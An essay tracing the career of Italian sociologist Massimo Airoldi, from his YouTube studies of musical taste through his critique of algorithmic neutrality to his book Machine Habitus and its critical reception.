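# Massimo Airoldi: from the sociology of musical taste to the sociology of algorithms

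## Training in Milan and the first studies of music on YouTube, 2007–2017

Massimo Airoldi is an Italian sociologist of culture at the University of Milan. His best-known book, *Machine Habitus* (Polity, dated 2022), is about machine learning systems that learn culture from data much as people learn it from their surroundings. Sociologists of taste have long asked where people's preferences come from, and who benefits when some are considered better than others. The same questions apply to software that learns from records of human choices, and Airoldi came to them through pop music.

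### Bourdieu's account of taste

This work draws on the theory of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued in *La Distinction*, a study of France in the 1960s, that people learn their tastes, and learn them unequally. Airoldi's doctoral thesis, *Digital Distinction* (2017), illustrates the argument with an example from Bourdieu. A person from an educated, prosperous home was likely to enjoy Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, a demanding collection of keyboard pieces, and to feel that enjoyment as natural, but Bourdieu attributed it to upbringing. He called the result a habitus, meaning the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their social surroundings and that guide what they do without deliberate thought.

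Enjoying Bach with ease also brought social advantage, as a diploma does. Bourdieu called the knowledge, tastes and credentials that bring such advantage cultural capital. A liking for Strauss's *Blue Danube* waltz instead lowered the listener's standing. Distinction is Bourdieu's account of how such differences in taste mark and maintain class differences, even when nobody intends it.

For Bourdieu, how people listened mattered more than what they listened to, and Airoldi objects to the simplified version of this theory, in which snobs listen to classical music and workers to pop songs. Educated listeners attend to form and keep a certain distance, whether they are hearing kitsch or Bach, while listeners without that training judge a piece by its content and its use. An educated person can therefore enjoy trashy pop without losing status.

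Many sociologists find the habitus too rigid. If class and childhood fix a person's dispositions, there is little room for change, and gender, age and ethnicity presumably shape those dispositions too. From the early 1990s, many also thought the theory was out of date. More people were going to university, old cultural rankings seemed to be weakening, and later almost all recorded music became available to anyone with an internet connection. In his thesis, Airoldi asked whether digital media had dismantled distinction.

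### A marketing agency, a restaurant and Twitter

Airoldi took a bachelor's degree in communication (2007–2010) and a master's in sociology (2010–2012) at Milan, both with full marks and honours, according to the CV published by the Università degli Studi di Milano. From May 2011 to September 2013 he did consumer research as a data analyst at Viralbeat, a digital marketing agency. In January 2014 he began a doctorate at NASP, the Network for the Advancement of Social and Political Studies, a graduate school in Milan. NASP's student page lists his first topic, still in the vocabulary of marketing, as the musical tastes of "Italian digital consumers".

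The idea had come a few months earlier, in a Chinese-Japanese restaurant on the edge of Milan. Airoldi writes in the preface to the thesis that a DJ was playing *musica neomelodica*, a Neapolitan style of pop that working-class audiences in the south love and educated Italians tend to despise. Diners in their forties were dancing between the tables. Airoldi walked in and felt disgust, a reaction he describes as "neither rational, nor entirely conscious". This description is close to a definition of the habitus, and he started from his own case.

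During his doctorate, Airoldi attended summer schools on text analysis at Essex and on text analysis and machine learning at Mannheim. From November 2015 to February 2016 he was a visiting student in the sociology department of the University of Amsterdam, where he also took a winter school in digital methods. Digital methods use data from online platforms, such as links, comments and recommendations, to study society.

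Some of this early work concerned Twitter. For *Crowds and value* (2016), Adam Arvidsson, Alessandro Caliandro, Airoldi and S. Barina collected 114,931 tweets about the boy band One Direction and similar groups. Arvidsson also co-supervised Airoldi's thesis, and Caliandro was an early supporter. The four researchers wanted to know how a crowd of Italian fans creates something of value, which on Twitter meant a place among the trending topics or a little fame for an individual fan. They concluded that the crowd does this through imitation driven by feeling, with little weighing of reasons. Tweets are good evidence of the imitation, but the feeling is harder to establish because a researcher has to infer it from the wording.

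Airoldi (2016), in *Studiare i «social media» con i «topic models»*, worked on a larger scale, with about 420,000 tweets by more than 88,000 users about that year's Sanremo festival, Italy's national song contest. A topic model is a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into possible themes, without a list of themes set in advance. Airoldi used it to identify the main ways of talking about the festival, and then the one each user mostly adopted.

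From September 2015 Airoldi was also a member of Milan's Public Opinion and Media Lab, whose list of studies includes two on Facebook activity around the city's 2016 elections. At the lab he studied the hashtag #RefugeesWelcome with Mauro Barisione and A. Michailidou. They treated it as a "digital movement of opinion" and published the work in 2019.

### How a recommender system learns

People choose their tweets with some care because tweets are public. YouTube's recommender system offered less guarded digital traces (the records people leave when they use online services). The system predicts what a user will want to see or hear next and suggests it.

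Airoldi (2015), in *Potrebbe interessarti anche* ("You might also be interested in"), explains how recommendation systems work. Some compare items and suggest, say, other articles with the same tag. Some rely on one user's past behaviour. Most use collaborative filtering, which draws on the behaviour of all users. The software counts what people who chose one item went on to choose, and when a new user picks that item, it suggests the items those people chose most often. Unlike a chart of the most popular songs, these suggestions depend on where the user starts. The method requires no knowledge of music or its genres.

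On YouTube in the mid-2010s, two videos became "related" once enough people had watched one straight after the other. Each video came with a list of 25 related videos. The list for Eric Clapton's "Drifting Blues", for example, included B.B. King's "Lucille".

Airoldi did not regard this method as neutral, because the companies that build recommender systems want clicks and sales, and because it favours majority habits. Amazon, for example, shows the buyer of a book by the philosopher Jean Baudrillard what others often buy with it, but not what they buy sometimes or rarely. There is also a risk of a feedback loop, in which people follow suggestions based on earlier behaviour and their behaviour grows more alike. But Airoldi saw an opportunity too, because the recommendations were a running record of which cultural goods people put together, and researchers could access part of it.

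### "Follow the algorithm"

Airoldi, Beraldo and Gandini (2016) used YouTube's recommendations to build a network of videos in *Follow the algorithm*, an article in the journal *Poetics*. Airoldi worked at a university in Milan, Davide Beraldo at one in Amsterdam and Alessandro Gandini at Middlesex. They started from some music videos, collected the videos that YouTube listed as related, and continued from there, collecting 22,141 videos in all. In the network, each video is a point and each recommendation is a line between two points.

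*Il network semantico di YouTube* (Airoldi, Beraldo and Gandini, 2018), a companion study of Italian music from the 1980s, began with 1,337 videos found by keyword on 19 November 2014. A script retrieved the 25 videos that YouTube listed as related to each of these, then did the same for the newly found videos. Airoldi and his colleagues kept only the 68,727 videos that YouTube categorised as music. They ran the script from a computer with no viewing history to avoid personalised recommendations.

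Network software then searches for clusters, which are groups of points with many lines among themselves and few to the outside. It uses no information about genre, and the researchers look at what each cluster has in common only after the software has found it. In the 1980s study, they named each cluster using the ten most frequent words in its titles, so that the names reflected the uploaders' vocabulary rather than their own.

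The 2016 network divided into 50 clusters of strikingly similar videos. Many clusters followed genre, such as "pop hits", "rock 90s" and "country", which were listed by Tubefilter (2016), a news site about online video. Others followed mood or occasion, such as "relaxing background music", "epic music/soundtrack" and "music for babies". The two kinds occupied separate halves of the map, connected mainly by piano and violin covers like Lindsey Stirling's. Catherine Sinow's Ars Technica article *How old, ambient Japanese music became a smash hit on YouTube* (2020), excerpted on MetaFilter, adds two clusters based on occasion, "Sounds of Nature" and "Hair Dryer Sound", and one of music from Ethiopia and South Sudan that looks more like a local scene.

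Airoldi and colleagues classed seven of the 50 clusters as "situational", meaning that the music in them was linked by the purpose and setting of listening. Sounds of rain and hair dryers, for example, belong together because someone might play either to fall asleep. The number of situational clusters does not show how much listening is of this kind. Airoldi and colleagues called all 50 clusters "crowd-generated music categories" because they were produced by millions of decisions about what to play next, with the algorithm's help.

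### What the network can and cannot show

Much of what the method finds is obvious, as Airoldi and colleagues admit about the 1980s study. Italians already associate the singers Giorgio Gaber and Enzo Jannacci with each other, for example. But the obvious results serve as a check on the method. Since the network recovers well-known associations, and 12 of its 56 clusters match real music scenes, from progressive rock to far-right rock, its less familiar results deserve some trust.

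YouTube suggested Pino Daniele's videos more often than any others beside neomelodic songs, but neomelodic singers never appeared beside his. Daniele was a widely respected Neapolitan guitarist and singer, and this one-way pattern is roughly what Bourdieu's work would lead one to expect when one style enjoys respect and its neighbour does not. Airoldi and his co-authors drew a more modest conclusion, that particular communities of listeners shape the lists of suggestions and that the links between them are often lopsided.

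The network also contains accidental links. Videos by Modà, a mainstream pop band, appeared in a cluster of Florentine new wave, perhaps because people had mistyped their searches for the Florentine band Moda. A few other clusters made no cultural sense to the authors.

A more serious limitation is that the network combines all listeners' behaviour and does not show what any individual played. A person may play punk in the morning and opera at night, but the map will still show the two genres far apart if most people do not. The network also lacks listeners' ages, education and jobs. The sample covers one region of YouTube at one point in time, and the authors could not say how well it represents the rest.

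YouTube never published its full formula for suggesting videos. Researchers can observe the suggestions and read what Google's engineers have written about sequential viewing, but they cannot work out the rule or the weight of its parts from the output. This makes the loop between suggestions and viewing a real difficulty. Airoldi and colleagues argue that people produce viewing sequences mainly through playlists and searches, so the links between videos reflect culture more than software. But Airoldi had noted in 2015 that related videos channel an important share of a video's audience. If so, YouTube itself created some of the closeness between two songs, and the network alone cannot show how much. The three researchers' map is therefore probably best described as showing taste as YouTube processed it.

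### The thesis: from videos back to listeners

In his thesis, dated 20 July 2017 and supervised by Federico Boni, Airoldi set out to study the missing listeners. He still began with a network of related videos. Starting from nine contemporary Italian pop songs, he collected 25 related videos for each and repeated the step five times, which gave 17,734 videos with 2,145,857 comments. A second sample, gathered by keyword, showed similar patterns. The field had three large regions: Italian music of the past, mainstream pop and rap.

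Airoldi then studied the comments, particularly about 5,000 hostile ones. Most comments on music videos are brief expressions of support and reveal little about taste. But people who attack a singer in public usually feel obliged to give a reason, which shows what standards they expect others to accept. The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot argued that people switch between standards of worth as the situation changes, whereas Bourdieu expected stable ways of judging that people carry with them from their upbringing. The comments split between "intellectual" and "popular" criteria, which fitted Bourdieu's theory better. Commenters also insulted the people who liked the music.

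Fifteen interviews with YouTube users from the same dataset showed that their families' cultural capital still influenced how they chose and judged music. Without prompting, the users also distinguished serious listening from easy listening that accompanies another activity, which gives some support to the situational clusters of 2016.

To study the social roots of taste, Airoldi sent an online questionnaire to nearly 20,000 users of a network of public libraries north-west of Milan and received 1,591 responses. Respondents reported what music they liked and disliked, the criteria they used to judge it, and which artists they associated with "good" and "bad" music. They also gave their education, their parents' education, their occupation, gender and age, and the number of books they owned. He analysed the answers with multiple correspondence analysis, a technique that maps multiple-choice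 answers so that those the same people tend to give appear close together. The main axes of the map show the largest differences among respondents.

The three main axes were intellectual versus popular taste, engagement with music versus detachment from it, and older versus younger generations. People's positions on these axes varied with education, occupation, gender and age. Less privileged groups were more likely to like the music that most people look down on. How people appreciated music was tied to social position even more closely than which music they preferred, and Airoldi concluded that both are rooted in class, education, gender and age.

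The result partly contradicts several rival views that Airoldi had set out to test. Douglas Holt, a consumer researcher, had suggested that classes now differ only in how they consume, not in which goods they choose. In Italy, Airoldi found that they still differed in both. Michèle Lamont's work suggested several separate hierarchies of worth and no common one. Airoldi did find separate rankings within different kinds of music, but he also found a few artists whom nearly everybody used as a yardstick of excellence or of bad taste. Zygmunt Bauman's claim that taste has become purely individual had the least support, and Airoldi (2021) later argued against it again, using YouTube data, in *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms*.

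The survey results cannot be generalised to Italy as a whole. About 8 per cent of the library users replied, and people who register at a library and then answer a long questionnaire about music are unlikely to be typical Italians. The parts of the thesis are also only loosely linked. Apart from the 15 interviewees, the people who insulted each other's taste on YouTube and the people who reported their education and occupation were different samples. Airoldi connected them through the artists and criteria that appear in both. This makes it plausible that the contempt on YouTube follows class lines, but does not show it for any particular commenter.

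## The years at emlyon business school, 2017–2021

In September 2017, weeks after finishing his thesis, Airoldi moved to emlyon business school in Lyon. He spent a year there as a postdoctoral researcher at the Lifestyle Research Center, which studies consumption, and was then an assistant professor from September 2018 to December 2021, according to the CV published by Università degli Studi di Milano. He mainly taught "Consumer Behaviour and Identity in a Digital World" and "Critical perspectives on digital culture". His profile for The Conversation, a news site with articles by academics, now described him as a "sociologist and consumer researcher".

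In Milan, Airoldi had used YouTube's recommendations as a record of how people group music, but he trusted this less as he read more about the algorithm. In Lyon he made the algorithm itself his subject. He told the sociologist Ash Watson that the idea of simply mapping society with such a tool was "quite an illusion", because the tool changes how people behave on the platform. The Australian ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society published their conversation as *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

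### The myth of the neutral algorithm

In *Sul mito della neutralità algoritmica* ("On the myth of algorithmic neutrality", 2018), Airoldi and the independent researcher Daniele Gambetta made the general case against the belief that a machine's decisions are objective because the machine has no human prejudices.

They begin with the word "algorithm". They use the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that what a society accepts as true depends partly on who holds power in it. A company can justify dismissals by pointing to an algorithm, whatever the software really does.

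The belief is older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz hoped for a language in which people could settle any dispute by calculation. In 1823 the British government funded Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, hoping to eliminate errors in navigation tables. In 2008 Chris Anderson announced in *Wired* that with enough data, science would no longer need theories.

Airoldi and Gambetta reply with the claim, from science and technology studies, that people design technologies for particular purposes, which shape the result. Thomas Edison's light bulb had to compete with gas on price, so in his patents he aimed to save expensive copper in the wires. Airoldi and Gambetta extend the point to science, citing Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of a Californian laboratory, where researchers spent most of their time turning debatable results into facts that nobody questioned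 any longer. With machine learning, human choices also enter through the data, because somebody has to select and label the examples.

Researchers at the University of Washington, for instance, trained a program to tell photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves. All the photographs of one animal had snow in them, and the program learned to detect snow. Airoldi and Gambetta point out that snow did separate the two groups in the data, and that the mistake was to assume the photographs represented huskies and wolves in general. They give a similar explanation for a controversial 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who reported that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces with 90 per cent accuracy. According to Airoldi and Gambetta, the criminals' pictures were mugshots, while the others came from the web and often showed people in a shirt and tie.

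Compas, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, had more serious consequences. The news organisation ProPublica found that, other things being equal, it systematically rated Black defendants as high risk. A 2018 study found it no more accurate than small groups of randomly chosen people, who were right 67 per cent of the time.

Automation also hides the people who still do some of the work. In September 2017 the British broadcaster Channel 4 reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" suggestions included the ingredients of a home-made bomb. The software had counted purchases correctly. Amazon then promised to update a list of banned keywords, which showed that its staff were already filtering the automatic suggestions. Even Bitcoin, a currency with no central authority, follows rules that reflect the ideas of the activists who wrote them, as the hacker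 and artist Jaromil Rojo had argued.

Most of these examples are failures, and an engineer could fix several of them with better data. The husky program, for instance, needed more varied photographs. The Amazon case is harder to dismiss because the counting was correct, and the result still reflected customers' habits and then the company's judgement about what to hide. Airoldi and Gambetta also hold that no technology has ever been neutral. If so, calling an algorithm non-neutral does not tell anyone whether to worry about it. Their proposals are more useful. They want methods that explain a model's decisions, so that people can find hidden biases, and they want ordinary users to have a say in the algorithms of large platforms.

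### Consumers, marketers and software

Airoldi's main collaborator in Lyon was Joonas Rokka, a professor of marketing and the director of the Lifestyle Research Center. Sociologists of taste mostly compare consumers with one another, while consumer researchers also study the companies that sell to them. In the 2010s, consumer researchers disagreed about who had gained from digital media. Some thought that consumption had become "liquid", meaning that people stream or rent things and move on, and that class and geography constrain them less. Others thought that companies were tracking and steering consumers while telling them they were in charge.

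In 2018, Airoldi and Rokka wrote a short article about Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used Facebook data for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. They gave a conference paper on "Algorithmic consumer cultures" in May 2019 and presented the full argument in *Algorithmic consumer culture* (2022), which appeared after Airoldi had left Lyon.

Their central term is "algorithmic articulation", which they adapt from a 1997 study of the Sony Walkman by Paul du Gay, Stuart Hall and colleagues. Sony marketed the device, but listeners found their own uses for it, such as making a private space on a crowded train, and these uses informed the marketing. Articulation is this joining of what producers offer and what consumers make of it. On a platform, software does part of the joining by turning a person's clicks into a prediction, and the prediction into an advertisement or a suggestion.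 The person follows, ignores or hides it, and the reaction becomes data for the next prediction.

Consumers therefore have some influence, and Airoldi and Rokka look for it at three levels. Individuals can block advertisements or enter false details. Groups can do more, as when the One Direction fans whom Airoldi had studied in Milan used mass retweets to push their favourites into Twitter's trending topics, or when Reddit users drove up GameStop's share price against the interests of hedge funds. People can also challenge how a whole market represents the world. In 2015 a Google image search for "hand" returned only white hands, until the Swedish artist Johanna Burai ran a campaign that brought pictures of black hands to the top.

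These cases are memorable, but they do not show how often resistance succeeds. Skipping a song also counts as influence in this scheme, though it mostly helps the platform keep the listener. Airoldi and Rokka concede that companies know far more than users do, and that many people lack the skills to resist. EM Lyon's popular summary, *Algorithms steering us?*, is more optimistic. It ends by claiming that algorithms do not control us more than we control them, but nothing in Airoldi and Rokka's article supports that claim.

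*Stealth Love*, a short story Airoldi wrote for *The Sociological Review* (2019), is set in London in 2028. A sociologist turned marketing professor takes his mother's pills to fool a health-tracking pillow and get a day off. He wants to find a woman he met by chance when the internet went down. To avoid being tracked, he rides an old bicycle without GPS, in a city where nobody can find their way without software any more. Airoldi told Watson that algorithms threaten serendipity, the chance of leaving an established path and meeting something different.

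### Finding taste in online data

If users and software influence each other, a researcher has to study the users as well as the recommendations. In *Ethnography and the digital fields of social media*, Airoldi (2018) asked where ethnographers, who study people by spending time among them, should go online. Some online settings, which he calls "contextual" fields, are bounded communities, such as a forum with regular members. Others, which he calls "meta-fields", exist only because metadata, the labels attached to a post, bring scattered posts together. Tweets with the hashtag #RefugeesWelcome, for example, come from people who mostly do not know one another and may never write about the subject again.

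The anthropologist George Marcus had urged ethnographers to follow their subject across several sites. A meta-field has no site to visit, so Airoldi calls this kind of work "un-sited". He tried out the distinction between the two kinds of field in an exploratory study of how European exchange students present themselves on Facebook. The two fields require different caution, because members of a community can explain to an outsider what a remark means, whereas in a meta-field the researcher sets the boundary by choosing a hashtag and loses much of the context.

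In *Digital traces of taste* (2021), Airoldi proposed that researchers use digital traces to study taste cultures (groups with similar preferences), taste regimes (shared standards of judgement) and taste experiences (what it is like to enjoy something). His example was Italian hip-hop on YouTube, whose listeners comment so much that many rappers mention them in their lyrics, often as "haters". He had presented an early version of the paper in Lyon in April 2018, and some of the data came from his thesis.

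YouTube comments can mislead a researcher who has no other data. One of Airoldi's interviewees had criticised another commenter on YouTube for misogyny, but often dismissed pop as "music for girls" in the interview.

### Taste boundaries on YouTube

In *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms* (2021), Airoldi argued that YouTube had not accelerated the weakening of divisions between genres. Paul DiMaggio had argued in 1987 that much of the Western world had entered a period of "cultural declassification", in which old categories of art were losing their influence. Many sociologists expected digital media to weaken these divisions further by giving people cheap access to almost everything.

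For DiMaggio, a genre exists because audiences perceive some works as similar, and the works' form or style does not determine it. A taste boundary is a division between such genres that is visible in people's behaviour. If there is a boundary between rap and classic rock, people who engage with one rarely engage with the other. Surveys usually ask people which genres they like, using a list the researcher has to fix beforehand. Airoldi instead wanted to see which divisions emerged from behaviour.

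He went back to the videos and comments he had collected for his thesis. The data dated from 2015, and the videos came from 8,478 Italian YouTube accounts. The recommendation network had 14,865 videos and 70,520 links. Of the videos these links started from, 44 per cent were contemporary Italian pop, 38 per cent classic Italian pop rock and 9.4 per cent Italian hip-hop. To study the users, he looked at which of the videos 202,509 people had interacted with.

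YouTube's suggestions mostly led to another video of the same genre. Even if YouTube had picked them at random from the same mix of genres, about 35 per cent would have stayed within a genre, because two genres made up most of the sample. Most users did not cross genre boundaries either, although some boundaries were stronger than others.

Airoldi attributes the pattern to a feedback loop between what people watch and what is suggested to them. Since people's tastes already differ by social group, the loop leads them back to the same kinds of music. He calls the result techno-social reproduction, meaning that people and algorithms maintain cultural patterns and inequalities by acting on each other.

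### Algorithm or habit?

The study cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of existing habits, because either alone, or both together, could produce the same network. The 2016 network of Airoldi and colleagues has the same problem. If rap fans watch a lot of rap, the software will link rap to rap without changing anybody's taste. But the software also influenced what people watched. Airoldi told Watson that, according to articles he had read, about 70 per cent of views came from related videos.

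To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people before and after a change in the recommendations, or compare people who receive recommendations with people who do not. Airoldi had only one sample, from one year. The problem is explicit in the description of his later project ALGOFEED: recommendations "confound" the data on users, because the software treats behaviour it has already influenced as evidence of what people prefer.

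Commenting takes more commitment than listening, so commenters are probably more loyal to a genre than the average listener. Using comments would therefore make the boundaries look sharper than they are. Italian hip-hop fans comment so much that some of the differences between genres may also come from how often fans comment.

The study is much stronger as evidence against the idea of liquid taste. Whatever caused the boundaries, they existed in 2015 among people who could listen to almost anything at little or no cost. But data from one year cannot show whether the boundaries had weakened since 1987.

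The 2025 conference paper *Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes* does examine change over time, and reports that recommendations generally reduced the variety of genres people heard, especially for those who started with broad tastes. People with narrow tastes heard somewhat more variety, but only in genres close to what they already liked. This fits Airoldi's view that recommendations do more than reflect habits, though his loop alone would give no reason to expect any widening.

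### How the book began

While at emlyon, Airoldi wanted to write a book with a sociological theory of automated inequality. In an interview with Rannisto and Tikka, *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien yhteiskunnassa* (2023), he said that computer scientists and activists had written most of the available work. He made an exception for Safiya Umoja Noble and Virginia Eubanks, whose books he found interesting but short on theory. Other social scientists discussed "algorithmic power" in the abstract and paid little attention to how machines learn from data.

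Airoldi had a subject but no clear argument. One morning in spring 2019, he woke at about five and could not get back to sleep. It occurred to him that the culture in code works as a kind of pseudo-habitus. A machine learning system is not aware of what it classifies, but like a person with a habitus, it acquires a practical sense of what goes with what. It learns this from training data, and the people behind those data have a particular class, education and ethnic origin. Airoldi told Watson that he at first saw the comparison as a possible metaphor.

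He sent a proposal to Polity, which had published translations of Bourdieu, and signed a contract in September 2019. He had a year and a half to write the book and spent the first half of that time reading and taking notes. The Covid lockdown then let him work on the book almost full time, up to twelve hours a day near the end.

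## Machine Habitus: the theory and its critics

Polity published Airoldi's *Machine Habitus* in December 2021, though the book is dated 2022. Luiss University Press published an Italian edition, *Machine habitus. Sociologia degli algoritmi*, in 2024. In about 200 pages, Airoldi asks how culture gets into the code of machine learning systems and how that code then affects culture.

Airoldi begins with an art project in which Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico put a simple chatbot called IAQOS on a tablet and wheeled it in a pushchair around Tor Pignattara, a multicultural and rather disadvantaged neighbourhood of Rome. The chatbot had not been trained on news articles or tweets, so it could learn only from the people who stopped to talk to it. Airoldi told Watson that it therefore picked up the nuances of one neighbourhood rather than a generic Italian, and that it would have picked up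 different ones in a richer part of the city. This local influence is harder to see in most systems, because their data come from millions of people in many places.

### How culture enters the code

A machine habitus is the set of "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" as it learns from data. According to Malte Rödl's review of *Machine Habitus* (2022), the book does not define the term until its fourth chapter. Airoldi calls the learning process "machine socialization". He divides it into three stages and compares each to something in a human life.

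Before the software learns anything, its designers decide what it is for. Suppose they count a suggestion as a success if the listener does not skip the song within thirty seconds. This seemingly technical choice favours songs that nobody minds over songs that a few people love. Airoldi calls the designers' part *deus in machina*, "god in the machine", and compares it to a person's genes. Marc Barbeta Viñas points out in a 2024 review of *Machine Habitus* that designers also come from particular parts of society, and their own habitus affects what they treat as relevant.

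The designers then train the system on a global data context, here the listening records of millions of people. Airoldi compares this to primary socialization, what children learn at home. If people who play Pino Daniele seldom go on to neomelodic singers, the system learns to keep the two apart, although nobody has programmed in the fact that educated Italians respect Daniele and look down on neomelodic singers. Airoldi calls the people who supply such data the machine's trainers. Some are paid workers, but most are ordinary users who may not know that they are training anything.

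Suppose a teacher in Milan opens an account and plays Daniele and some jazz guitar. Her choices are the local data context, and the system adapts to them, much as adults go on learning from new jobs and new friends. Airoldi writes that "there is nothing personal in automated music recommendation", because taste comes from social conditions that many people share. The recommendations feel personal to the teacher, but her listening record partly reflects her education and background, and the system predicts her next song from what similar listeners play.

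The three stages fit some systems better than others. Rödl reports that for Airoldi, unsupervised systems skip the middle stage because they have no global data context. But in computer science "unsupervised" only means that nobody has labelled the examples, and engineers can run such a method on data from all their users. The software that found clusters in Airoldi's own YouTube networks worked without labels, on links from a great many viewers. It would be more natural to say that such systems do go through the middle stage, but without labelled examples.

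### How code acts in culture

Airoldi thinks two things matter most once people start using the system. Information asymmetry is the gap between what the system has recorded about its users and what they understand about it. Cultural alignment is the fit between an algorithm's outputs and the dispositions of a user or a society. (This differs from the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI research, which is making AI follow human intentions.) He uses the two to distinguish four kinds of interaction.

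Suppose the service has years of data on the teacher and she has little idea how it works. If its suggestions suit her, the result is reinforcement, and she hears more jazz guitar and has no reason to look elsewhere. If they don't suit her, the service may still change her taste by nudging her, which Airoldi calls transformation. For example, it might add a rap song to every playlist until she gets used to rap.

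The other two kinds arise when the asymmetry is low. In co-production, for example, the teacher understands that her skips and likes steer the suggestions, and uses them to put together music for a party. In what Airoldi calls disillusionment, the service misjudges who is listening, for example offering her cartoon songs after her nephew borrows the account for a weekend.

However, the asymmetry can be low either because the user understands the system well or because the system has little data on the user. A new subscriber who knows nothing about recommender systems therefore ends up in the same category as an expert who is steering one, though the new subscriber is hardly collaborating with it.

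One kind of interaction can also turn into another. If the nudging works and the teacher comes to like rap, the next rap song suits her, and the service is reinforcing a taste that it helped to create. Her listening record alone would not show where the taste came from. Guilherme Cavalcante Silva, reviewing *Machine Habitus* (2022), summarises Airoldi as warning that attempts to trace cause and effect between algorithms and social change produce only technocratic and fatalist accounts. But "reinforcement" and "transformation" are claims about cause and effect, so it is hard to see how a researcher could use these terms without tracing cause and effect.

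### Four scenarios for social boundaries

Airoldi then asks how millions of such interactions affect a field over the years. A field is Bourdieu's word for an arena, such as music or politics, in which people compete for standing. Some of its boundaries are symbolic, consisting of rankings and associations in people's minds and in the outputs of algorithms. Others are social and concern who has money, connections and prestige. Symbolic boundaries can become social ones. For example, a neomelodic singer whom no recommender places beside respected musicians may lose listeners and income.

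Change can come through the local data context, one user at a time, or through the global data context, for everybody on the platform. In either case, the system can reinforce existing boundaries or transform them. Airoldi orders the four resulting scenarios by how much they affect the distribution of power in the field.

Boundary differentiation has the smallest effect. The system reinforces each user's existing preferences, so the teacher hears more of what she already plays and a rap fan hears more rap. Silva's example is the filter bubble, in which people see mostly content that matches their own views.

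In boundary fragmentation, the system nudges individual users towards things they do not know. The teacher might be recommended some neomelodic songs and like them, while a neomelodic fan might discover jazz. These users then cross the old boundary, though most people may still respect it.

Boundary normalisation happens across the whole platform. Silva's example is Google's autocomplete, which finishes a search with words that reflect collective habits, so a common association appears even to people who had never made it themselves. On the music service, a newcomer with no opinion of neomelodic music would find it separated from other music and might take this separation as natural. Silva calls this scenario "boundary mobilization", but Rödl and Barbeta Viñas both call it normalisation, which describes it better.

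Boundary reconfiguration, in which the company changes the system's goals or assumptions and users have to adjust, has the largest effect. Silva mentions the algorithm that ranks posts on Instagram. The music service could do something similar by rewarding unfamiliar songs instead of songs that nobody skips, which would change who gets heard.

The genre boundaries that Airoldi had found on YouTube probably count as normalisation, since they ran across the whole platform. He expects reinforcement to be the usual outcome. According to Barbeta Viñas, he shares Bourdieu's view that real change in a field is unlikely, especially change that would rearrange its parts.

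Evidence could refute this expectation, but not the four scenarios themselves, because they cover every combination of the two distinctions. They give researchers a vocabulary for comparing platforms but do not predict which scenario a given design will produce. Airoldi calls them "no more than static approximations" of practices that keep changing. People also use several platforms at once, and one may push them towards something that another keeps away from them.

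### Beyond correcting bias

Computer scientists say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that bad data produce bad results. In the interview with Rannisto and Tikka, Airoldi proposed "Society In, Society Out" instead. He regards bias as only the most visible result of machine socialization, and told Watson that studying only bias in machines is like studying only prejudices and stereotypes in people. The culture a machine absorbs also lets it translate a book without understanding the language, or recommend music to experts without knowing any music history.

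An accurate system can preserve a hierarchy of taste just as well as a faulty one. Auditors might find that the streaming service recommends too few women, and the engineers might correct that, but the service would still not recommend neomelodic singers to the teacher. Auditors looking for wrong predictions would not find a problem, because she probably would have skipped their songs.

A measurable bias gives engineers and regulators something to fix, which "culture" does not. Airoldi does not want to abandon research on bias. In the abstract for *Machine Habitus*, an Aalto University talk in Finland, he says this research would benefit from a sociological view of how machines and society shape each other. He had noticed that hundreds of millions of euros a year were going into the ethics and risks of AI, while most large-scale empirical studies came from computer scientists.

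Airoldi proposes that researchers follow the machine's creators, its users, the medium and the algorithm. Interviews and observation suit the creators and users, because researchers need to know what these people imagine the machine is doing. To follow the algorithm, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a platform recommends, then compare the recommendations with what the volunteers do. This work is difficult because commercial models are secret and change constantly. But Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that social scientists are used to black boxes, since they have always studied people, and that a model is probably more transparent than a person.

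Rödl found little in the book about how the design of platforms, the medium on which people and algorithms meet, shapes everyday life. He noted that "affordances", the usual term for what a design allows people to do, is missing from the index. Silva, by contrast, credits Airoldi with taking the constraints of platforms into account. Autoplay shows why design matters, because the next suggestion plays unless the listener stops it, however good or bad the prediction is.

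At the end of the book, Airoldi argues for "ignorant" machines, which would have more equal exchanges with people, in place of opaque systems that seem to know everything about their users. IAQOS is the obvious model. It started with no knowledge, and Airoldi described it to Watson as a kind of collective memory of the neighbourhood's stories and sayings. He thinks the problem is the culture embedded in technology and how companies use it, rather than technology itself.

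However, IAQOS was an art project that did not need to make a profit, while an ignorant music service would have to compete with services that guess better. Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that artists, activists and researchers have shown that a different AI is possible and relatively easy to build. It may be easy to build, but Airoldi himself was very pessimistic about the commercial extraction of data, which he blamed for most of the problems, and an ignorant machine would have to do without much of that data.

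Barbeta Viñas argues that Airoldi's value-free sociology leaves the question of what AI is for unaddressed through most of the book, and that a more critical approach, along the lines of philosophers of technology such as Bernard Stiegler and Jacques Ellul, might have gone deeper. The reviewer also finds many topics thinly treated and some chapters repetitive, with much about culture and leisure and little about work or political participation. The streaming service is a leisure example, in which a poor song recommendation wastes three minutes of the teacher's time. An algorithm that allocates shifts or ranks job applicants can affect someone's livelihood, and that person may have no way to reject the result. Even so, Barbeta Viñas considers the book original and fundamental to a critical sociology of algorithms.

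### Was it new, and does it leave room for change?

Rödl warns that scholars of science and technology may find parts of the book redundant. These scholars had long argued that machines take part in social life, and Silva remarks that if Airoldi had nothing more to say, he "came too late to the party". Before Airoldi's book, Romele and Rodighiero (2020) had also suggested, in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, that Bourdieu's theory suits today's digital technologies better than Bruno Latour's.

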